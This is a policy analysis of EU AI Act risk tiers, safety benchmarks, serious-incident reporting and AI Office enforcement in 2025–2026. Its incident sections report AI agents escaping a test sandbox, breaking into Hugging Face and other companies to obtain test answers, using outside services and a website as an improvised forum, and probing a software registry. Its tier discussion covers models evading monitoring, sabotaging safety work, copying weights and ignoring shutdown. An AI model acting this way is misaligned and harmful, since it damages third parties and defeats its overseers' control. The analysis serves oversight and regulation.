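A company that wants to release a model also has a reason to choose assumptions that make the risk look lower. It can cut an estimate from €180 million to €90 million by assuming its filters work better, but it can't reduce a count of 13 successful intrusions to 9 without changing the test. The model's ability to carry out intrusions also remains if someone later steals it or bypasses the filters.

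These advantages depend on tiers that are specific enough to test. Even with such tiers, a company still needs to estimate harm, because a capability threshold already reflects a view about it. A company that starts Tier 2 at 10 intrusions presumably believes that the danger becomes much greater around that number. If the company states its estimate separately, the AI Office can question that belief.

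### Models that are "similarly safe or safer"

Appendix 2 reduces the work for a model that is no more dangerous than an older one, called the *safe reference model*. The reference model must either have gone through the full assessment or have been on the market before the Code was published on 10 July 2025. The provider must know it in detail, which normally rules out a competitor's closed model, and must have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

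The new model qualifies if it meets three conditions:

- The provider foresees no materially different scenario for the risk.
- The model scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error or minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
- No known difference in the model's design, behaviour or safeguards could foreseeably increase the risk materially.

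The comparison applies to one risk at a time, so a model could qualify for CBRN and still be subject to the full requirements for cyber offence. For a risk that qualifies, the provider doesn't have to arrange independent external evaluations before release or give outside evaluators free access afterwards. If the reference model loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

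This is a sensible way to avoid testing every small update from scratch, but it has two weaknesses. A model from before July 2025 can serve as a reference without having been assessed under the Code. Small gains can also accumulate, because a new model that completes a reduced assessment could become the reference for the next one. After ten such steps, the latest model might be considerably more capable than the first. The Code's ban on material increases in risk applies at each step, and Appendix 2 doesn't expressly require a comparison with the original model.

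### METR's sample Framework

METR wrote its sample Framework from the point of view of a hypothetical developer. It warns that the sample may not fully comply with the Code and doesn't necessarily represent its idea of a good framework. The version of August 2025 is still a useful reference because some of its tiers are unusually concrete:

- **Cyber offence:** the model solves, half the time, offensive challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours.
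- **CBRN:** the model's guidance significantly raises a non-expert's chance of making or using a chemical or biological weapon that could kill more than 100 people.
- **AI research, under loss of control:** the model completes, half the time, realistic machine-learning projects that take experts at least eight hours, or it more than doubles the speed of researchers' work.
- **Sabotage, also under loss of control:** the model could undermine its developer's own safety work, for instance by disabling monitoring or corrupting the training of its successor.

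The sample also links tiers to safeguards. For example, before a company releases a model in the cyber tier, it has to verify the identity of customers who want the advanced cyber capabilities. For harmful manipulation, METR lists possible safeguards but leaves the tier blank for the developer to fill in.

### The companies' tiers

The Frameworks that signatories send to the AI Office may differ from the policies they publish. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (November 2025) compared Measure 4.1 with the public policies of several companies. The OpenAI and Anthropic policies it used dated from April and May 2025, before the final Code. Google DeepMind's was from September, and xAI had updated its Risk Management Framework on 20 August, about three weeks after announcing that it would sign the safety chapter.

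OpenAI and Anthropic have since published separate documents for legal compliance. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the public summary of its EU Framework and also serves as its framework under California law. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary one. The table compares the public tiers of three signatories with METR's sample.

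| Risk | METR's sample | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | One tier, chemical and biological only | Three tiers, worded for chemical and biological threats | Tiers in the compliance framework; voluntary thresholds for chemical and biological weapons | Misuse level |
| Cyber offence | One tier | Three tiers | Tiers in the compliance framework; no voluntary threshold | Misuse level |
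| Harmful manipulation | Blank | None | In the compliance framework; no voluntary threshold | Misuse level |
| Loss of control | Separate tiers for AI research and sabotage | Three tiers, mostly exploratory | Tiers in the compliance framework; voluntary thresholds for automated research and misaligned AI | One domain for machine-learning research and misalignment |

OpenAI's summary addresses only the four named risks and mentions none that OpenAI found through its own search. The company's definition of systemic risk includes a model's material contribution to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. These figures indicate how severe a harm must be to count, but OpenAI doesn't publish what probability of such harm it would accept.

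### CBRN and cyber tiers

OpenAI's second CBRN tier begins when a model can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats. The third covers models that enable experts to develop highly dangerous new threats, or that can complete the whole process without human intervention. OpenAI measures the assistance against the tools available in 2021. This fixed baseline keeps a dangerous model from dropping to a lower tier just because its competitors have caught up. But a model can be in Tier 2 without helping novices more than last year's models did, so we can't tell from the tier whether the risk is specific to the frontier.

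OpenAI has no separate tiers for nuclear or radiological risks. It cites classified information and physical barriers, such as access to fissile material, as reasons, and says it will continue to research these threats. METR excludes both risks from its sample for similar practical reasons, and adds that radiological weapons would probably cause relatively few deaths. These may be good reasons to rate the risks as low, but a provider still has to assess those risks.

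A model reaches OpenAI's second cyber tier if it can automate either complete operations against "reasonably hardened" targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful software flaws. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successful attacks on the AI Security Institute's Zero Energy range fit that description fairly well. Success on one simulated network can't show that a model has reached the third tier, which requires either working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or new attack strategies that the model carries out from a high-level goal alone.

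OpenAI decides in advance which test scores would suggest that a model may have entered a new tier, but its public summary doesn't give those scores, so outsiders can't tell how many successful intrusions would be enough. METR's eight-hour threshold is easier to check, although a company could still influence the result by choosing easier or harder challenges.

OpenAI's older policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, has its own levels. A model at the "Critical" level needs safeguards during development, even if the company has no plan to release it. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it strengthened safeguards and prepared a new version of the policy. Measure 4.2 requires that kind of decision when the risks of continuing development are unacceptable.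 If a model also reached the top cyber tier of OpenAI's EU Framework, the company would have to add a fourth tier.

### Manipulation

OpenAI has no tiers for harmful manipulation and doesn't yet estimate its probability or severity. It calls its approach exploratory and argues that monitoring after release often addresses risks such as influence operations better than testing before release.

This argument has some merit, because the harm from a persuasive model depends heavily on how many people it reaches. But the Code names manipulation as a risk, so Measure 4.1 requires risk tiers for it and Measure 3.4 requires an estimate. Judging by the public summary, OpenAI's Framework meets neither requirement. The unredacted version might contain more, but that seems unlikely because the company describes its method as early-stage.

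A provider can set a tier for manipulation without predicting the outcome of an election. The tier could start where conversations with the model change people's opinions twice as much as conversations with trained human persuaders. Google DeepMind has used a capability level for this risk since September 2025, when it described the level as covering models with "powerful manipulative capabilities" that someone could misuse. That wording is no more precise than OpenAI's cyber tiers, but it gives Google DeepMind's evaluators a threshold to test against.

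Anthropic's position is less clear. *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) introduced the company's compliance framework without mentioning manipulation, but in July 2026 Anthropic listed manipulation among the risks the framework covers. Anthropic may have added it in between, or the 2025 announcement may have left it out because the announcement concerned a California law. Anthropic's voluntary policy still has no manipulation threshold.

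### Loss of control

For loss of control, the companies differ mainly in what they measure. OpenAI's tiers combine a model's skill at long tasks with its ability to escape detection. A Tier 2 model can both work about as well as a human expert on complex, sustained tasks and reliably evade several kinds of monitoring. A model that matches the expert but is easy to catch has no clear tier. METR's separate tiers for research and sabotage avoid this problem.

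The research thresholds of METR and Anthropic sound alike, but a model could meet one and not the other. METR's tier starts when a model more than doubles the speed of researchers' work. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that its threshold refers to a doubling of overall progress in AI capabilities, not of researchers' productivity. If researchers worked 2.2 times as fast but had to wait for scarce computing power, overall progress might be only 1.4 times as fast. The model would then be in METR's tier but below Anthropic's threshold. The difference already matters because METR's estimate of the speed-up in research at Anthropic is close to a doubling.

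In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the research threshold then in force, but acknowledged that ruling out that a model had reached it was increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. Because of this, it had committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model reached the threshold. Under a comparable rule, OpenAI has treated models as having reached a threshold when it couldn't rule that out. Both rules act as safety margins because they require more caution when the evidence is unclear.

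In April 2026, Google DeepMind updated its *Frontier Safety Framework*, merging machine-learning research and misalignment into one domain and adding "tracked capability levels" alongside the existing critical levels in some domains. The framework also has separate steps for assessing the risk that remains after safeguards and for deciding whether to accept it, so its structure is quite close to the Code's. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considered the update an improvement but criticised the company's reliance on internal judgment with little external accountability.

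Most of these thresholds describe what a model could do. OpenAI's second tier, for example, covers models that can exploit gaps in monitoring "if incentivized to do so". Loss of control also depends on what a model tends to do, and the Code allows companies to include propensities in their tiers. A company could add a threshold for how often a model exploits these gaps without any incentive. Two models with the same ability to hide their actions might then be in different tiers, and the tiers would reflect the actual risk more closely.

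### What general benchmarks measure

A company might start measuring its tiers with public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. *Bench-2-CoP* examined how well six of them, with 194,955 questions in total, cover the Code's lists of capabilities and propensities. The six include MMLU, a large test of academic and professional knowledge, and BBQ, a test for social bias.

Experts first labeled 597 questions by hand. The researchers then used Gemini 2.5 Flash, the AI model that agreed with the experts most closely, to label the entire collection. On a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, it scored 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities. The researchers used 13 capabilities and 9 propensities, while the final Code has 14 and 10. Their list lacks the capability concerning serious infringements of fundamental rights and merges the two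 kinds of misalignment into one.

| Capability or propensity | Questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 |
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving | 642 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| CBRN capabilities | 17 |
| Power-seeking and resistance to changed goals | 15 |
| Self-reasoning | 11 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
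| Evading oversight; self-replication or self-improvement; automating AI research; colluding or failing to coordinate with other AI | 0 |

The researchers also grouped these results under the four named risks and reported coverage of 88.2% for manipulation, 1.7% for CBRN, 0.8% for cyber offence and 0.4% for loss of control. The manipulation figure is misleading because it comes almost entirely from questions about hallucination and bias, and it can count a question more than once if the question has several labels. Only 642 questions, or 0.3% of the total, concern the ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive. The loss of control figure also overstates coverage, because 813 of its 844 questions are about misalignment, and most of those test knowledge of ethical theories.

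These results show that high scores on popular general benchmarks provide almost no information about most of the named risks. This affects the "similarly safe or safer" rule in particular, because a provider can't use a benchmark with no questions on evading oversight to show that a new model is no better at evading it.

*Bench-2-CoP* does not show that suitable tests are lacking altogether, although it sometimes comes close to claiming this. It covers six mostly general benchmarks and acknowledges that companies also use specialised, often confidential evaluations. METR lists public tests for several areas where *Bench-2-CoP* found no questions, including RepliBench for self-replication and RE-Bench for AI research. For manipulation, METR lists only two studies, one on the persuasiveness of language models and one on AI-generated propaganda.

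### The Systemic Risk Index

*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (September 2026) uses more specialised material. It assigns 1,188 items selected from 19 public benchmarks to the four named risks and tests 18 models.

Each model first receives the original item. This result doesn't count towards the score, because the model may have seen the item in training. The model then receives four variations, such as a paraphrase or a follow-up that asks whether it is sure of its answer. Finally, the researchers put the request into an invented work setting with instructions, documents and some pressure to complete the task. They grade responses against the benchmark's fixed answers where it has them, and otherwise use two AI models as graders.

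Average scores, where higher means safer behaviour, ranged from 44.8 out of 100 for Mistral Small 4 to 89.9 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Counting only each model's worst response to every item lowered scores by between 14.8 and 36.6 points. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B had nearly the same average, about 72, but their worst-case scores were 35.8 and 50.3. In the work settings, scores rose for some models and fell for others. DeepSeek V4 Pro's score fell from 69.0 on the reworded items to 51.5 in the work settings, while Claude Haiku 4.5's rose from 86.7 to 93.2.

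Part of the worst-case drop comes simply from counting several attempts together. If a model has an independent 90% chance of responding safely on each of five attempts, it will respond safely on all five only 59% of the time. The lower figure still matters because an attacker can try several wordings, but it doesn't show that any particular wording is especially effective.

The manipulation scores call for the most caution. A human reviewer compared 96 reworded or expanded items with the originals and found that 83% still tested the same harm. The share was 67% for manipulation items, and only half for manipulation items with simple changes of wording or tone. A low manipulation score may therefore partly reflect a change in what the questions test.

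The index mostly measures whether a model goes along with harmful requests, which is a propensity. It can't place a model in a capability tier. A weak model that agrees to help with a weapon may score worse than a strong model that usually refuses, even though the weak model's help would be useless. Users of the dashboard can adjust for this by giving weight to a model's general capability, using the formula

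score = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

where s is the safety score, c is the capability score and w is the weight, from 0 to 1. Take a strong model with s = 88 and c = 60, and a weak one with s = 45 and c = 20. With no weight on capability, the strong model is far ahead, at 88 to 45. With w = 0.5, the scores are 59.3 and 60.0, so the weak model is slightly ahead. General capability is also a poor substitute for the specific ability to build a weapon or break into a network.

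With or without this adjustment, the score can't serve as the estimate of harm that Measure 3.4 requires. The researchers say that the index doesn't measure legal compliance. Of the 21 users they surveyed, 20 agreed that they understood what the displayed score meant, but only 10 agreed that they understood what it did not represent.

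## Reporting serious incidents to the AI Office

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures. Where appropriate, providers must also inform national authorities.

Article 3(49) classifies serious incidents by their results. In the wording that DLA Piper (2025) quotes, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these harms:

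- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of Union law that protects fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

This definition has none of the conditions that make systemic risk so hard to identify, and a single death is enough to meet it. But it also contains vague terms. DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of them undefined, and that companies trying to build reporting procedures have criticised this.

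### Deadlines and contents of a report

The Act gives no number of days. Commitment 9 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets four deadlines for a signatory's first report:

| Result of the incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft or self-copying of model weights | 5 days |
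| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health, breach of fundamental-rights law, serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days |

The time limit for reporting runs from the day the signatory learns that its model was involved. The signatory needs only a reasonable suspicion, not proof, that the model caused the harm.

The first report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model and the evidence of its involvement, the company's response, and any action it recommends to the authorities. The company then updates the report at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident. Within 60 days of the resolution, it submits a final report that adds an analysis of the root cause, including any safeguards that failed. For example, a company that learned on 1 March of its model's part in a cyberattack would submit its first report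 by 6 March and an update by 3 April. If it resolved the incident on 20 April, its final report would be due by 19 June.

A company that never looked for incidents would never trigger the reporting deadlines, so the Code requires signatories to search sources such as police reports, the press, social media and incident databases, and to tell users and downstream companies how to report problems. It also states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* compares this to data-breach notifications under the GDPR, which do not automatically lead to sanctions, but adds that it remains to be seen whether the principle will hold in practice.

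The five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches raises a legal problem, because the Act's definition of a serious incident in Article 3(49) doesn't mention them. The Code could be read as adding a fifth kind of serious incident. But its glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over competing interpretations, so a signatory could argue that it has to report a breach only if it also causes one of the harms in Article 3(49). The broader reading fits the Code's purpose better, and it is hard to see why the drafters would have listed the copying of model weights if they wanted reports only after further damage. Only the Act's definition applies to Meta and other companies that haven't signed the Code.

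### Near misses

A *near miss* is a situation where a serious incident could have happened but didn't. If a man uses a model to plan a poisoning and the police arrest him before he hurts anyone, that is a near miss, and the model's provider doesn't have to file a report. The provider has to mention a near miss only if it is reasonably likely to be connected to a serious incident that the provider is reporting.

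The provider must still consider near misses, along with serious incidents, when it lists a model's risks. If near misses suggest that a model's risks are no longer acceptable, the provider may also have to review its Framework early, rather than waiting for the regular review every 12 months. The review covers whether the Framework is still adequate and whether the provider has followed it.

These rules also cover near misses involving similar models, so a failed attack using an Anthropic model could give Google a reason to review its Framework. But Google can act only if it hears about the attack, and Anthropic has no duty under Commitment 9 to report an isolated near miss to anyone. The AI Office could pass on these reports if companies volunteered them.

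### The triggers and the four named risks

The reporting rules sort events by harm, while the named risks mix capabilities, events and conditions. The following invented cases show where the two lists diverge:

| Event | Named risk | First report |
|---|---|---|
| Someone releases a pathogen with a model's help, and a person dies | CBRN | 10 days |
| A cyberattack permanently disables a city's water supply | Cyber offence | 2 days |
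| A model copies its own weights to an outside server | Loss of control | 5 days |
| A model ignores shutdown commands for a day but damages nothing | Loss of control | None |
| A chatbot campaign misleads a million voters without breaching rights law | Harmful manipulation | None |
| A hiring product unlawfully rejects applicants from a minority | None | 15 days |

The Code's lists of systemic risks and reportable incidents match best for CBRN and cyber offence, where an attack usually causes a reportable harm or breach. They match worst for loss of control, which the Code defines as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. If a loss of control causes none of the listed harms, the provider must report it only if it is also a cybersecurity breach. The AI Office might therefore not hear about a model that ignored shutdown commands until a later model did the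 same and caused damage.

The drafters left discrimination off the list of named risks, but a provider must still report unlawful discrimination, even if it doesn't consider discrimination a systemic risk. It must then take the incident into account the next time it lists the model's risks. Reporting can therefore bring a rights risk back into the assessment, but only after people have been harmed. The provider may also be slow to find out, because it doesn't see the decisions employers make with the model.

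The definition requires harm to health or property to be "serious" but does not require this of rights breaches. Under a literal reading, unlawfully processing one customer's data might be reportable. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* describes a narrower approach in the draft guidance, which counts only breaches that significantly interfere with Charter rights on a large scale. Its examples include discriminatory recruitment and credit scoring that excludes people from certain areas. The draft concerned high-risk systems, but the AI Office would need a good reason to interpret the same definition differently for models.

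### The break-in at Hugging Face

The first major test of these rules came in July 2026. On 16 July, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the agent had run on OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype.

OpenAI had been testing how well the models could carry out cyberattacks. It had made them less likely to refuse such tasks and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous activity. The test environment was supposed to keep the models off the open internet, but they got out, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke into its production systems to get them. OpenAI described them as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion.

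In an update on 28 July, OpenAI said the models had also used accounts on four other services during the incident. It had found a few similar cases in other evaluations, but none as serious. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

Anthropic had the same problem as OpenAI. On 30 July, it disclosed that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, Foo reported for Reuters in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

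### Cyber offence, loss of control or both?

The break-in was a sophisticated cyberattack, but it does not fit the named risk of cyber offence exactly, because the definition covers "large-scale" attacks and the models' main target was one platform. However, many developers depend on that platform, so an attacker with worse intentions could have done much wider damage. The models also showed the capabilities that the definition lists, such as finding and exploiting software flaws automatically.

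The incident arguably counts as loss of control because OpenAI lost the ability to "direct" the models. Its staff had confined them to a closed environment, but the models left it and attacked an outside company without being told to. OpenAI could still shut them down, since it later deactivated the prototype, but losing one of the three abilities is enough.

The incident is best classed as both loss of control, which explains why it happened, and cyber offence, which describes what the models did. A company that can't keep a model away from other people's servers during a test isn't reliably directing it, even if the model's goal came from the company. One could object that the models were solving a hacking test, as OpenAI had asked, and merely went further than it expected. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, consider it arguable that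 "loss of control" doesn't apply to cases like this, and they point out that the answer depends on details such as the models' instructions and how hard it was to stop them.

OpenAI didn't have to settle this question before reporting, because the deadlines depend on the incident's result. But the answer matters for the next risk assessment. A company that filed the incident only under cyber offence might improve its filters against hackers and pay too little attention to models that exceed their instructions. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists planned measures against both problems, including stronger network protections, monitoring of the models' written reasoning and changes to alignment training.

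### Did OpenAI have to report it?

If the Code's cybersecurity trigger is sufficient by itself, the five-day deadline applied. The two-day deadline probably didn't, since nothing suggests a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Whether the Act alone required a report is less certain. Arnold and Llerena describe the monetary harm as limited and mention no injuries, so a duty to report would require damage to property or a breach of rights law, for instance if the models had unlawfully accessed personal data.

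Whether the models were on the market also matters. OpenAI contrasts GPT-5.6 Sol with a "pre-release" model, which implies that Sol was already available. The tested version of Sol had weaker safeguards than the public one, but the Code counts such versions as part of the same model. The prototype was never meant for release, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes unreleased research models. Sol's involvement was therefore probably enough to bring the incident under the rules. OpenAI would have had a much stronger argument for not reporting the incident if the prototype had acted alone.

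Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about how far the Act applies to these incidents. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. That gap could be serious, because developers often use their most capable models internally, with fewer safeguards, before releasing anything comparable to the public.

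American state laws offer even less certainty. Arnold and Llerena examined the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which share a definition of a critical safety incident. Three of its four categories require actual harm. The fourth covers a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, except in evaluations designed to provoke deception. Arnold and Llerena conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report under any of these laws. They recommend that legislators make loss of control reportable even without harm, which would also close the main gap in the Code. Legislators would need to set a sensible threshold, or companies would have to report every test in which a model ignored an instruction.

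### What OpenAI reported and what it left out

OpenAI notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face break-in. Commission officials said on 31 July that both OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them before going public, according to Foo. If OpenAI discovered its models' involvement on or after 16 July, a report before its announcement on 21 July would have met the five-day deadline. OpenAI's July statement gives no date for the discovery, so it doesn't show whether the company met the deadline.

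Two other incidents went unreported. In September, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* revealed that OpenAI had filed no formal report about RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent security researchers said OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry in May and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used it for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the alleged attempts. OpenAI also filed no report about a German-language website that its agents had used as an improvised discussion forum.

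The public facts don't quite establish Euractiv's claim that OpenAI broke the rules by not reporting the RubyGems incident. If the agents did nothing harmful, there was no serious incident. If they tried to break in and failed, it was arguably a near miss, which doesn't need a separate report. OpenAI would have broken the rules if the agents had caused a serious cybersecurity breach, or if it had reason to suspect they had. Euractiv's inference that OpenAI may read "serious" narrowly is better supported, since OpenAI reported only the gravest of the three incidents.

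Outsiders discovered the RubyGems incident, which is a bad sign for a system that depends on companies to report their own incidents. The Commission had urged developers earlier that month to take incident reporting seriously. OpenAI has since announced an internal procedure for reporting such cases faster.

### How the AI Office has used its powers

The AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, less than two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes three escalating powers, starting with requests for documents and information. The Office can also evaluate models. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists the strongest measures, which are orders to reduce risks, requests to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever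 is higher. Refusing to answer a request for information can itself lead to a fine, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models covered by Article 55 received additional questions about their duties under that article. The Commission didn't name the recipients. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), the questions concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and some providers received none because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

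In October, the Commission's Henna Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises a Euronews report that the Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the summer's break-ins after it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. It is unclear whether these requests were part of the August round.

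The latest reported step came in November, when the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. According to Uuk, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safeguards. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Asking for the number of incidents suggests the Commission doesn't assume every incident was reported to it.

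The AI Office has few people for this work. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports, citing a Commission official, that the Office had 145 staff, including 34 on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has proposed another 38 posts, subject to the 2027 budget. A panel of 60 independent experts supports the Office. People who work for AI companies can confidentially report possible violations to the Office through a new whistleblower tool.

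Some critics want faster action. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology firms, complained in July that Europe had met the Hugging Face break-in with "silence". In November, several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to follow the information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and market bans. They also want the EU to be able to verify what companies declare about their own models. The way the RubyGems incident came to light supports that request.

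### The AI Office's apparent priorities

The reported questions mostly concern cyber offence, loss of control and the security of the models. Borak (2026), in *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts*, had written on 31 July that the Office was expected to begin with widespread problems such as safety and security. The focus may therefore be partly deliberate, though that month's incidents would have led any regulator to focus on the same issues.

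Fundamental rights are less visible in the published accounts of the requests. In August, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) listed threats to fundamental rights beside the four named risks, as if they had the same standing. Yet none of these accounts mentions discrimination, and the Commission has been investigating the Grok images under the DSA. The accounts don't mention manipulation or CBRN risks either. The Office has hired a consortium to help evaluate CBRN risks, so a lack of reported questions is weak evidence that it considers a risk unimportant.

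Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research organisation, told Soares that cyber risks were a possible starting point, but that the AI Office shouldn't neglect biological risks or loss of control just because no visible warning had occurred. Incident reports make it easy to neglect such risks because they draw attention to harms that have already happened.

The full questions and the companies' answers could show whether the Office also asked about rights, manipulation and biology. The steps reported up to early December 2026 were all requests for information, so companies still don't know how the Office interprets "serious" or whether it considers an unreleased prototype covered. A decision on RubyGems would help clarify what counts as serious, but the question about prototypes may have to wait for an incident that involves no released model.
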